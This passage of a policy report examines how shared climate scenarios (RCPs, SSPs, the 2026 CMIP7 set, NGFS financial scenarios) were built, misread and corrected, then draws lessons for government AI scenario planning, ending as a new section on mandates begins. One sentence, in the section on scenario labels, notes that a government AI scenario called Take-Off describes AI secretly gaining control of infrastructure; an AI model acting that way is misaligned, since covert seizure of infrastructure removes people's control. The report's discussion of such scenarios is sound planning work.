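The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published six emissions scenarios in the early 1990s and a new set in 2000. *The use of climate information to estimate future mortality*, a review of research on deaths from heat, reports that the scenario writers began the 2000 set with four stories about population, technology and energy. They worked out the greenhouse gas emissions each story would produce, and climate modellers could then calculate the warming.

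According to RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), the energy modellers who write the scenarios didn't have time to start from scratch when the next set was due, so they picked four paths for greenhouse gas concentrations from the published literature and left the social stories for later. Climate modellers could use these paths, called the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), immediately. The number in a name such as RCP8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

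Researchers then wrote five stories of how society might develop, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). SSP1 describes sustainable development, SSP2 a continuation of current trends, SSP3 rivalry between regions, SSP4 inequality, and SSP5 growth powered by fossil fuels. The scenario SSP5-8.5 combines the fifth story with the highest level of heating.

The newest set came out in 2026. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model.

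| Generation | What its makers started from | IPCC reports | Warming by 2100 in the highest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2000 scenarios** | Four social stories | 2001 and 2007 | 4.6°C |
| **RCPs** | Four levels of heating | 2013 | 4.9°C |
| **SSPs** | Five social stories combined with levels of heating | 2021 | 4.6°C |
| **2026 scenarios** | Seven emissions paths | Due 2028–29 | 3.3°C |

Running one scenario through a detailed model of the Earth takes so much computing that each climate modelling group can manage only a few, as Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. If each group chose its own scenarios instead of sharing a set, nobody could tell whether two results differed because of the models or the emissions.

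Designing common climate scenarios and running them through models is slow. Van Vuuren and colleagues began designing the 2026 set at a meeting in Reading in June 2023. They consulted an advisory group of about 80 people, went through several rounds of review and published the design in April 2026. The SSP scenarios took so long to run through the climate models that some of the years they projected, 2015 to 2020, had passed by the time the results came out.

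### One cell of the grid

Combining social stories with levels of warming produces a grid of scenarios. The 2026 set's High scenario, for example, uses SSP3, the world of regional rivalry, and assumes that governments roll back their climate policies. An energy and economic model uses the story's population, income and technology to calculate emissions, which reach 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100 and total about 3,820 billion tonnes from 2024. Hausfather's climate model estimates that these emissions would cause 3.3°C of warming, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4°C because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

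The story behind a scenario also affects researchers' estimates of harm. The modelling teams found that SSP5 could produce about the same emissions as SSP3, so both worlds could have the same heatwaves. In a hypothetical city with a million elderly residents, 80 per cent of them might have air conditioning in the richer SSP5 world, leaving 200,000 exposed to the heat, but only 30 per cent might have it in SSP3, leaving 700,000 exposed. The designers chose SSP3 for the High scenario because adapting would be harder in its fragmented world.

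The same story can also be paired with very different levels of warming. Four of the seven new scenarios use SSP2, and their warming in 2100 ranges from 1.7°C to 2.9°C, mainly because their climate policies differ. A researcher can therefore keep assumptions about society roughly constant and estimate what a policy would achieve.

Each SSP-RCP combination still contains assumptions that its label doesn't reveal. *Distribution of economic damages due to climate-driven sea-level rise across European regions* pairs SSP5 with RCP8.5 and assumes that governments build no new coastal defences after 2015. This is a legitimate way to estimate how much is at stake, but a finance ministry that read the result as a forecast would be assuming that even the Netherlands will build no new defences during decades of sea-level rise.

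### How the worst case became "business as usual"

The researchers who selected RCP8.5 wanted a scenario near the top of the range. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, place it at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available without new climate policy. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100, and coal use grows fivefold. Yet many scientists came to call it "business as usual", as if the world would follow this path unless governments acted. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

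Treating RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, as the default future has affected policy research. A South Korean study, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, describes RCP8.5 as what happens if current emissions continue, and estimates the benefits of climate policy by comparing it with RCP4.5, a lower-emissions scenario. If emissions were never likely to follow RCP8.5, the study overstates those benefits, because it counts damage that probably wouldn't have happened even without the policy.

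In January 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in the journal *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Clean energy had become cheaper and coal use had levelled off, so RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year.

Other climate scientists disagreed about how much this mattered. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, Mann (2020) contrasted the 3°C of warming that Hausfather expected with the 3 to 5°C usually cited from IPCC projections. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think doing so would achieve much.

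Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) made the main defence of RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Total emissions since 2005 had come within 1 per cent of the scenario's, according to a summary by their institute, the Woodwell Climate Research Center, titled *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*. The three researchers also judged RCP8.5 the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies.

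The match with past emissions is real but is a poor guide to 2100, because scenarios that start from the same point take time to separate. Suppose emissions start at 40 billion tonnes a year and stay there in one scenario but grow by 1.5 per cent a year in another. After 15 years, cumulative emissions are only 11 per cent larger in the second scenario (667 against 600 billion tonnes). After 80 years, they are 91 per cent larger (about 6,110 against 3,200). On Schwalm and colleagues' own measure, two mid-range scenarios from the SSP generation also fitted near-term emissions better than SSP5-8.5. Their argument is better suited to assessing flood risk in 2035 than to describing the end of the century.

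The dispute went on for years. In 2021 Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, still defended describing RCP8.5 as "business as usual", in a passage quoted in Pielke Jr.'s *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026). By contrast, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) used a separate collection of probabilistic projections to estimate the chance of emissions in 2100 exceeding those of SSP5-8.5 at well under 1 per cent.

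Van Vuuren and colleagues left emissions that high out of the 2026 set because they "have become implausible". RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, treats this as a routine update, because each generation of scenarios has replaced the last. Pielke, a longstanding critic of RCP8.5, replies that governments had already built the scenario into policy and regulation. Replacing old scenarios is normal, but a planned replacement doesn't correct the studies and rules that already depend on the old set.

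Hausfather and colleagues give the most convincing account of what changed. RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario, was never likely, and progress on clean energy has since made it less so. Comparing RCP8.5 with the path under current policies suggests that this progress has cut expected warming by 1.7°C. The reduction is about 0.7°C if the baseline is instead the average scenario without new policy. Using the worst case as the baseline therefore more than doubles the apparent achievement.

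Severe warming also remains possible despite the end of RCP8.5. Hausfather finds a one-in-four chance of more than 4°C of warming by 2150 in the Medium scenario, which keeps policies as they stood in 2025.

Like GO-Science's AI scenarios, the RCPs had no probabilities, but many readers treated one pathway as a forecast anyway. Van Vuuren and colleagues still assign no probabilities, but they warn that their Medium scenario is not the "most likely" one. AI scenario teams could add a similar one-line warning to whichever scenario looks most like a continuation of the present.

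### Research, reporting and policy

The common climate scenarios succeeded most clearly in research. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe model runs based on the SSP scenarios as the backbone of the IPCC's last assessment of the physical science. The scenarios are also used in distant fields. *The current and future global distribution and population at risk of dengue* used them to project where the disease might spread. Such wide use makes mistakes hard to undo. Revkin, in *The Old Worst-Case CO₂ Emissions Track Has Long Been History*, quotes the energy analyst Michael Liebreich's count of 105,000 papers that mention RCP8.5. Liebreich thinks perhaps most of them use it inappropriately, though a keyword search can't establish that.

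Common scenarios also help with reporting. In December 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) published new indicators of the climate risks to banks and investment funds. Cyprus Mail's *Bank-financed carbon emissions fall by more than a third, ECB finds* (2026) reports that under the climate scenario RCP4.5, Greece has the euro area's largest projected increase in the need for cooling, while Estonia and Finland are less exposed. Because the ECB applied one scenario to every country, a reader can attribute the difference to geography rather than to national statisticians choosing different scenarios. The ECB's use of RCP4.5, which is now two generations old, also shows how long a scenario can stay in use.

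It is less clear that common scenarios have changed climate policy. Governments have had them throughout, but the policies in place in 2025 lead to about 2.9°C of warming in the Medium scenario, although governments agreed in Paris to hold it well below 2°C. They might have done even less without common scenarios, but this can't be tested. Hausfather and colleagues attribute the fall in the cost of solar power to American research, German and Japanese subsidies and Chinese investment, none of which required governments to plan from one set of scenarios.

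A shared set can also become a political target. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, recounts in *Factcheck* (2026) that a White House order of May 2025 named RCP8.5 as an example of the previous administration's misleading use of science. A year later President Trump falsely announced that the UN's top climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC was attacked even though it has left scenario-making to researchers since the 2000 set. American officials may also dislike the new set, because its High scenario depends on governments rolling back climate policy, as the Trump administration is doing.

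### From a scenario to a bank's losses

Bank supervisors use scenarios for a narrower purpose, to assess whether climate change, or the policies against it, could leave borrowers unable to repay their loans. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of central banks and supervisors founded in December 2017, publishes a common set of scenarios for this. The US Federal Reserve left the group in January 2025. The NGFS had 147 members in December 2025 (NGFS, 2025) and about 150 by September 2026 (De Meulemeester, 2026).

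The network develops the scenarios with the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and other institutes, according to PreventionWeb's *Newly published climate scenarios for the financial system*. They combine three models of energy, land and the economy with a model of national economies and tools for projecting climate impacts. The NGFS (2025) highlights three contrasting scenarios in a guide for users:

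- **Net Zero 2050.** Governments act immediately and strictly, and warming is 1.5°C in 2100. The main danger to banks is transition risk, meaning losses caused by the move away from fossil fuels.
- **Fragmented World.** Countries with net-zero targets achieve only about 80 per cent of their goals, and the others keep their current policies. Warming reaches about 2.4°C, so banks face both transition risk and physical risk, which means damage from the climate itself.
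- **Current Policies.** Governments do nothing more, and warming reaches about 3°C. Physical risk dominates.

Suppose a supervisor wants to know how the Net Zero 2050 scenario would affect a bank that has lent €100 million to cement makers. The scenario supplies a carbon price, energy costs and national output. The supervisor, or the bank following its instructions, estimates how these would change the cement makers' profits. It then uses the profits to estimate the probability that the firms default and the share of the loan the bank would lose if they did. Multiplying the €100 million by both gives the expected loss.

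| Assumption | Probability of default | Share lost in a default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new climate policy | 2% | 40% | €0.8 million |
| Net Zero 2050, firms absorb the whole carbon price | 6% | 50% | €3.0 million |
| Net Zero 2050, firms pass half of it on to customers | 4% | 45% | €1.8 million |

These figures are invented, but the problem is general. Two supervisors could both use Net Zero 2050 correctly, and one could report an extra loss of €2.2 million while the other reported €1 million for the same loan. To compare their results, they would have to agree on the later steps as well as the scenario.

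Published estimates for whole countries vary widely too. Scope Ratings, a credit rating agency, used three NGFS scenarios to estimate the losses that countries would suffer over 30 years. *Climate risks could cost Spain up to 6.8% of its GDP* (Lennkh-Yunus) puts Spain's losses at 3.8 to 6.8 per cent of GDP. The estimates for Germany and Italy range from no loss to 5 per cent, and those for Japan from a gain of 1 per cent to a loss of nearly 6. Both the scenario and the model vary within these ranges, so they don't show how much two analysts' estimates would differ for the same scenario. But readers can learn little from a headline figure "based on the NGFS scenarios" without knowing the method behind it.

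Supervisors haven't all used the same version either. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used the second version in their stress tests, according to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*. Singapore's supervisor used the third, while Hong Kong's and the Bank of Japan used the fourth. Some of these differences arose because the tests took place at different times, but a bank that operates in both London and Hong Kong would still need to adjust for them.

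The NGFS published its guide in November 2025, eight years after the network was founded, because users had asked for clearer explanations of the assumptions and stories behind the scenarios. Those users include specialists who work with economic models, so officials in a labour ministry would probably need at least as much help with a set of AI scenarios.

The network coordinates analysis but leaves decisions to supervisors. It tells users that they are still responsible for managing their own risks, and a supervisor who finds large losses doesn't have to act on them. Supervisors also supplement the common scenarios. The Bank of England (2026) collected data on banks' climate-related credit losses and separately estimated what would happen if investors suddenly repriced shares and bonds to reflect climate risk. It found that the fall in prices could be comparable to recent episodes of market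 stress.

### When the study behind the numbers failed

To estimate physical risk, the NGFS needs a damage function, a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost economic output. In November 2024 it adopted a new one for the fifth version of its long-term scenarios, taken from a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* that year. The NGFS (2024) told users that the new function reflected the latest science and produced higher losses. The formula accounted for rainfall and variations in temperature as well as average warming, and it allowed the effects of a bad year to persist.

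The network's new estimates of climate damage were three times its earlier ones, reaching 15 per cent of world GDP by 2050 and 30 per cent by 2100, according to *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* by Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank. Carbon Tracker thought even these estimates were too low.

Other organisations soon passed the numbers on. *New NGFS scenarios*, from the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, explained the new formula to the bank's readers. Ortec Finance, which sells risk software to financial institutions, added the new version to its product and reported that projected physical damage by mid-century had risen two- to fourfold. A pension fund using that software could therefore have relied on the *Nature* study without knowing it.

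In August 2025 the NGFS warned users that other researchers had found two problems with the study. Its results changed if the analysts removed Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained inaccuracies. It might also have understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions tend to have the same weather and so don't provide independent evidence. If a study covers 100 districts that move together in groups of four, for example, it has only about 25 independent observations. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of that number, so the true margin of error is twice as wide as it would be if all 100 districts were independent.

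Kotz, Levermann and Wenz told Retraction Watch that they broadly accepted the criticisms and had corrected both their data and their method. In an early notice, the NGFS (2024) described the effect on the results as limited. But *Nature* retracted the study on 3 December 2025, and according to the retraction note, reproduced in Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*, the authors recognised that the changes were too substantial for a correction. Both statements can be true, because a revision can greatly widen the range of uncertainty while moving the central estimate only a little.

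Because the scenarios were shared, the error spread quickly, but the network could also correct it in one place. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS published a statement explaining which outputs were affected. Those that included the study's damage estimates were in doubt. Results that covered only transition risk, such as the cement example, mostly remained usable, as did a separate set of short-term scenarios. If fifty supervisors had each copied the formula into their own scenarios, tracing it would have been much harder.

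The correction didn't give users a replacement, though. The NGFS promised an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, but these weren't among the recent items in its online publications list in late October. For most of a year, a bank estimating physical risk could either go back to the older formula, which left out several effects, or use numbers from a retracted study. Lower estimates weren't necessarily safer, since a dispute over the size of the damage is no reason to assume it will be small, as the title of EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* suggests.

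The network's sources also weren't very independent of one another. The study came from researchers at the Potsdam Institute, which helps to build the scenarios, and Wenz co-wrote both the study and the older formula. The NGFS has since set up an independent scientific advisory committee. It could go further and publish two or three rival damage estimates within each scenario. Users would keep the common names and emissions paths but would see at once where the experts disagreed. This would keep the main benefit of a shared set and add some of the protection that competing sets offer.

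### What AI governance can borrow

The grid is the most useful idea to borrow. Governments could agree on a few levels of AI capability, much as climate researchers agreed on the RCPs, and each could then write its own social scenarios. The OECD's four trajectories already cover capability alone. A British ministry could combine one of them, Progress Continues, with a scenario in which firms keep most of their staff and another in which they don't. A Brazilian ministry could combine the same trajectory with scenarios about its own economy.

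The grid would suit AI less well. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the global climate whether it comes from Texas or Shanxi, so climate modellers can largely ignore who emitted it. The effects of a very capable AI model depend heavily on who controls it and what they want. Two worlds with the same AI abilities could therefore differ much more than two worlds with 3°C of warming, so governments would probably need a second shared variable for who controls the leading systems.

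The NGFS's list of affected outputs is also worth copying. GO-Science, for example, cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. If researchers found a serious flaw in those measurements, departments would need to know which scenarios and stress tests relied on them. A scenario team could record this from the start by listing the main evidence behind each important line of a scenario.

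AI lacks much of what makes the climate scenario sets work. Many climate research groups run the same emissions through different models of the same physics, and they can check those models against public temperature records. No comparable model can calculate British unemployment from the Take-Off scenario, and AI companies hold much of the best evidence privately. Climate researchers also have institutions that have organised successive rounds of this work since the late 1990s. Even so, a set takes about five years to get from its first design meeting to an IPCC report, whereas GO-Science replaced its AI scenarios after 14 months.

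Unlike AI scenario teams, bank supervisors can also require a bank to hand over data on its loans and to run a test in a prescribed way.

The NGFS's short-term scenarios may be a better model for AI than any scenarios that run to 2100. The network developed the four scenarios with a few academic partners, and they run only to 2030, according to SDG News' *NGFS Launches Short-Term Climate Scenarios to Help Central Banks*. A handful of finance ministries could try something similar with Transformation Economy once they agreed on an unemployment rate, a fall in income tax revenue and a date.

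## Whether scenarios change what officials understand and decide

Climate researchers run shared scenarios through models, but officials would mostly read and discuss an AI scenario set. Its value therefore depends on whether they interpret the wording in the same way and whether the exercise improves their judgement. Psychologists have studied both questions, though mostly with students or the public and on subjects other than AI.

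### Whether a shared label has a shared meaning

The IPCC's reports describe likelihood in words that they define as probabilities. "Likely" means above 66 per cent, "very likely" above 90, "unlikely" below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10.

In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a test of these terms with 25 samples of laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants saw the panel's statements either in words alone or with a numerical range added, and judged what probability they conveyed. Those who saw only words read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. For example, someone might take "very likely" to mean 70 per cent.

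Adding the numbers helped in every country. Fordham University reports that it doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms and brought interpretations in different countries closer together. Even then, if one reader in five was right before, three in five would still misread the term. Budescu (2016) has advised the panel to print a range with each word and to let authors narrow it when the evidence allows, for instance from 60–85 per cent to 65–75 per cent for "likely".

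Interpretations also vary with readers' backgrounds. In two experiments, British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the panel's definitions, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person. Among American readers, interpretations varied with ideology and beliefs about climate change.

Officials who have had a briefing may interpret labels better than the public. But "Take-Off" is harder to interpret than "likely" because it covers capability, jobs, security and the balance of power. In development economics, take-off also means the point at which a poor country's growth becomes self-sustaining, so a finance official might expect the scenario to be good news, even though it describes AI secretly gaining control of infrastructure. If people read extreme scenario names as milder than intended, as they do extreme probability terms,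 officials would prepare for a milder Take-Off than GO-Science described. This is a guess, since the experiments tested probability terms, not scenario names.

Adding numbers would probably help here too, which is one more reason for departments to exchange scores and figures along with scenario names.

### Experiments on judgement

Few experiments have tested scenario planning, though organisations have long used it. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three that tested its effect on managers' judgement, and all three used students as participants.

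In experiments on confidence that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, MBA students chose a business question they knew, such as a firm's future market share, and gave a range they expected the answer to fall in. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. This is probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. But there was no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they were asked to think again.

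Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in a 1996 experiment that did have a control group. Psychology undergraduates forecast trends such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who hadn't. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the control group or because of how well the students knew the subjects.

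Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias in 252 graduate management students. Framing bias means choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a minister might approve a retraining scheme when told that 70 per cent of trainees find work, but reject the same scheme when told that 30 per cent remain unemployed. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated their own decisions, so the reported improvement may partly show that they liked the method.

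Phadnis and colleagues asked working experts, including transport executives and government planners, to judge real American investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. The organisers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. At the workshop, the groups spent the morning on their own scenarios and the afternoon comparing results. The experts gave their recommendations before the workshop, after working on their own scenario and at the end.

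| Host | What the experts judged | Judgements compared | Change from before the workshop to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State transport department** | 16 investments | 343 | 55% of judgements changed, with no clear overall shift in confidence |
| **Ocean port** | 15 investments | 285 | 69% changed; average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after |
| **Federal transport agency** | Strategies for 13 types of infrastructure | 351 | Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

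The scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall, but many of them changed their minds. At the port, working with a single scenario tended to move experts' opinions of investments in the direction that scenario favoured. Where a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of its members' changes of view on that investment were favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changes. Where a group had found an investment wasteful, 69 per cent were unfavourable, compared with 53 per cent of all changes.

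These figures probably overstate the effect. People often answer differently when asked the same question twice, and without a control group we can't tell how many would have changed their answers anyway. The experts' own votes also helped decide which investments counted as useful. An expert who came to like a rail line during the morning would both vote for it and recommend it more strongly afterwards, so some of the agreement is automatic. And the 351 judgements at the federal agency came from only 27 people, which makes them much weaker evidence than 351 independent opinions.

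The shift towards flexibility is still encouraging. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, while the most flexible one set money aside for a type of infrastructure and left the choice of projects for later. A labour ministry could similarly fund retraining before deciding which occupations it will cover. But half of the final recommendations were for the least flexible strategy, perhaps because American infrastructure was in poor repair and the experts wanted something built.

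The single-scenario result matters for the British stress test because each group works on only one scenario. An official who works on Take-Off and leaves before the groups compare notes may be biased towards that scenario. The most confident officials will be the hardest to influence. At the port, experts who had been certain of a judgement changed it 37 per cent of the time after one scenario, compared with 71 per cent for all judgements. Part of that gap exists because someone who is already certain can't become more certain.

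### When detail makes everything seem likely

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about 20 years measuring political experts' forecasts, asked experts to imagine scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for Japan's economy. Beforehand, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent, according to the economics site Econlib (2006). The experts also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

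Suppose an official assigns probabilities to three outcomes for AI progress by 2030, and they add up to 100 per cent. A workshop then explores the third outcome, acceleration, in detail. Participants describe three ways it could happen: a company automates its own research, a government launches a crash programme, or a much cheaper training method spreads quickly. Each story is vivid, and the official, judging them separately, gives them probabilities of 20, 20 and 15 per cent.

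| Outcome by 2030 | Before the workshop | After it | After rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress slows** | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| **Progress continues** | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| **Progress accelerates** | 15% | 55% | 39% |
| **Total** | 100% | 140% | 100% |

The arithmetic in the last column is correct, but the official now thinks acceleration is more than twice as likely as before, despite learning nothing new about AI. That can change a decision. Spending £1 billion to avert a £5 billion loss isn't worthwhile at a probability of 15 per cent, but it is at 39 per cent.

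An official may be right to give a scenario a higher probability after a workshop, because the workshop may have brought up a path the official had overlooked. But the official should then be able to explain why the other outcomes have become less likely. Leaving probabilities out of a scenario set doesn't prevent unjustified increases, since readers form their own impressions of how likely each scenario is. Organisers could reduce the problem by describing every scenario in similar detail and asking for all the probabilities together.

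Open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were more prone to this error than experts committed to one theory. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book of the same name, LeCompte adds that once they saw the inconsistency, the committed experts tended to return to their original estimates, while the open-minded ones moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise, as in the last column of the table. There is limited evidence that this made their forecasts worse.

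Schoemaker argued that scenarios work by using one bias to offset another. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, even though every added detail makes the story less probable, so a detailed scenario can weaken their confidence in the future they already expect. A vivid Take-Off scenario may usefully correct an official who is sure that AI progress will slow, but it may only confuse one who is already undecided.

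Better training can apparently help forecasters. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, including Tetlock, randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or none. The scenario module took about 45 minutes and warned people about probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

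In the first year, 1,593 people made forecasts under these conditions, and 85 questions counted towards their scores. Both kinds of training improved accuracy overall, but probability training helped more. The researchers scored errors from 0 (perfect) to 2, and answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. In the first week of a question, people working alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In two middle weeks of each question, people with scenario training did no better than those without training. Both groups averaged 0.40, compared with 0.36 for people with probability training. Untrained people who worked in teams averaged 0.33 in those weeks, so some of the benefit of a scenario workshop may come from the discussion.

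The tournament's questions stayed open for about three months on average, so its results don't show how well anyone can forecast 2030. They do suggest that officials should learn some probability before they start writing scenarios.

### What Mont Fleur changed

The best-known attempt to give political opponents a common set of scenarios took place in South Africa while the country was negotiating an end to white minority rule. From September 1991 to March 1992, a team of 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people held three workshops at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town. They took part as individuals and didn't commit their organisations to anything. They began with 30 stories, one of which had the Chinese army helping to liberate South Africa, and discarded those they found implausible or inconsistent. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* reprints the final four:

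- **Ostrich.** The government avoids a negotiated settlement and stays unrepresentative.
- **Lame Duck.** There is a settlement, but the transition is slow and indecisive.
- **Icarus.** A new government takes over quickly and spends more than the economy can sustain.
- **Flight of the Flamingos.** Sustainable policies lead to democracy and growth that includes everyone.

The team published its work as a newspaper insert, made a video and spoke to more than fifty groups. The scenarios' names caught on. President F.W. de Klerk reportedly said "I am not an Ostrich", a church sermon featured the Flamingos, and someone raised the danger of a Lame Duck on a rural radio phone-in.

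People on different sides therefore shared a vocabulary, even if they hadn't attended the workshops, but it is less clear that they shared an understanding. De Klerk could reject the unflattering label "ostrich" without accepting the team's view of a fair settlement. The names were partly arguments, since three of the stories were warnings and the fourth was the outcome the team wanted. The team's report also describes the group as left-of-centre. The Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in the negotiations, wasn't represented. The facilitator, Adam Kahane, regarded the party's absence as a failing.

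The participants themselves agreed on more. According to Kahane, they came to accept that armed revolution, continued minority rule and socialism would all fail. They reached this view by discussing what would happen, without having to negotiate over what each side wanted.

The main evidence that Mont Fleur affected policy concerns its Icarus scenario. When Nelson Mandela left prison in 1990, his party, the African National Congress (ANC), favoured widespread nationalisation. Once in power, it followed a much more cautious economic policy. Mont Fleur participants Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni helped to run that policy as finance minister and central bank governor. Thought Leader, a South African blog site, quotes Mboweni as saying "we are not Icarus" in his inaugural speech in 1999. Manuel said that Mont Fleur did not lead directly to GEAR, the government's economic plan, but that a fair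 amount of the plan went back to the exercise.

Manuel also described the influence of a briefing by Derek Keys, the economics minister. After the team presented its scenarios to some cabinet ministers, Keys showed the team slides about the dire state of the economy. Manuel discussed them with Mandela, who warned in an interview the following week that a democratic government might inherit an economy it couldn't repair. Mont Fleur helped bring Manuel and Keys together, but it was Keys's account of the economy's current state that reached Mandela.

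The ANC had also begun to moderate its views earlier. The historian Bill Freund points to policy documents from before 1990 and to a 1989 meeting in Switzerland between future ANC policymakers, including Mboweni, and representatives of the finance ministry. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer, 2004) reports that other scenarios also reached large audiences. Between 25,000 and 30,000 people attended talks on a set from the mining company Anglo American, and more than 45,000 attended presentations of a set from the financial firms Nedcor and Old Mutual. Pierre Wack, formerly of Shell, worked on both sets.

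Some critics quoted by Galer thought the exercises were part of a campaign by large companies to keep the next government friendly to business. If they are right, the scenarios influenced policy in the direction their sponsors wanted. This criticism fits Mont Fleur less well, because a university economist started it with money from a German foundation and the Swiss development agency.

A study for the UN Development Programme in 2000 said that Mont Fleur could be called "a spectacular success", but it relied mainly on interviews with participants. In a later article for the Mail & Guardian, Kahane claimed only that the project had made "some contribution" to South Africa's transition, which seems about right. An evaluation of a scenario process in Mali supports similar caution. ASSAR, a climate adaptation research project, concluded from it that scenarios can stimulate major change if they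 are part of a broader programme of engagement and learning.

### What AI role-play exercises show

Officials also take part in role-play exercises about AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI emergency. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

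This is fairly close to a trial of shared material across governments. But the officials played members of a cabinet, and a German official can work out what Germany should do without learning how a French colleague understands the same emergency.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a US exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response. RAND designs each scenario in the series as both an urgent crisis and a signpost on the way to transformative AI, so players must consider the incident and the wider future together. Running one scenario four times also lets the organisers compare groups that started with the same facts.

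Intelligence Rising, a game about AI competition between states and companies, has a longer record, including an analysis of 43 games that drew on a structured discussion with the game's three senior facilitators. Facilitators are well placed to notice which strategies recur, but they can't know how much each player's judgement changed or what the player did differently at work a year later. To find out, organisers would need to question participants before and after the game and compare them with similar officials who didn't play.

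### A test between two governments

No published study appears to have tested whether a shared AI scenario set helps governments understand each other. One could do so with officials from two friendly countries, such as Britain and Canada. Each would send 60 people from its labour, finance and security departments, and the organisers would randomly pair every British official with a Canadian in a similar job. All 60 pairs would read the same short briefing on AI and talk for two hours. The organisers would divide them at random into three groups of 20 pairs:

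- The first group would get only the briefing.
- The second would also get GO-Science's five scenarios.
- The third would get the scenarios with figures attached, such as an unemployment rate for each.

Afterwards, the officials would separately answer questions about a new situation and predict their partners' answers. Suppose a British official would plan for 12 per cent unemployment and expects the Canadian official to say 11, but the Canadian says 7. They disagree by five percentage points, but the British official thinks they disagree by only one. A useful scenario set should make these predictions more accurate, even if the officials still disagree.

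The organisers should also collect probabilities for every outcome before and after, to check for the effect Tetlock found. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey that asked about AI's abilities and the risk of losing control of it, and the organisers could borrow some of its questions.

With 20 pairs in each group, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 63 pairs per group, or 378 officials in total. The three European exercises involved at most 60, so several governments would probably have to pool their results.

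To learn whether the exercise affected decisions, the organisers would have to ask the officials about six months later which plans they had changed and whether they had contacted their partners again. Some would have made contact simply because they had met, as Manuel and Keys did. If the pairs who got only the briefing did as well as the others, governments should fund more meetings between officials before commissioning more scenarios.

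## How legal mandates and secrecy limit what can be shared

Officials who find a shared scenario useful may not be free to use it. The law assigns each department or agency certain tasks, and much of an AI scenario may fall outside them. A scenario detailed enough to plan from may also contain secrets that officials can't share with the people they want to plan with.

### Scenarios outside a body's mandate

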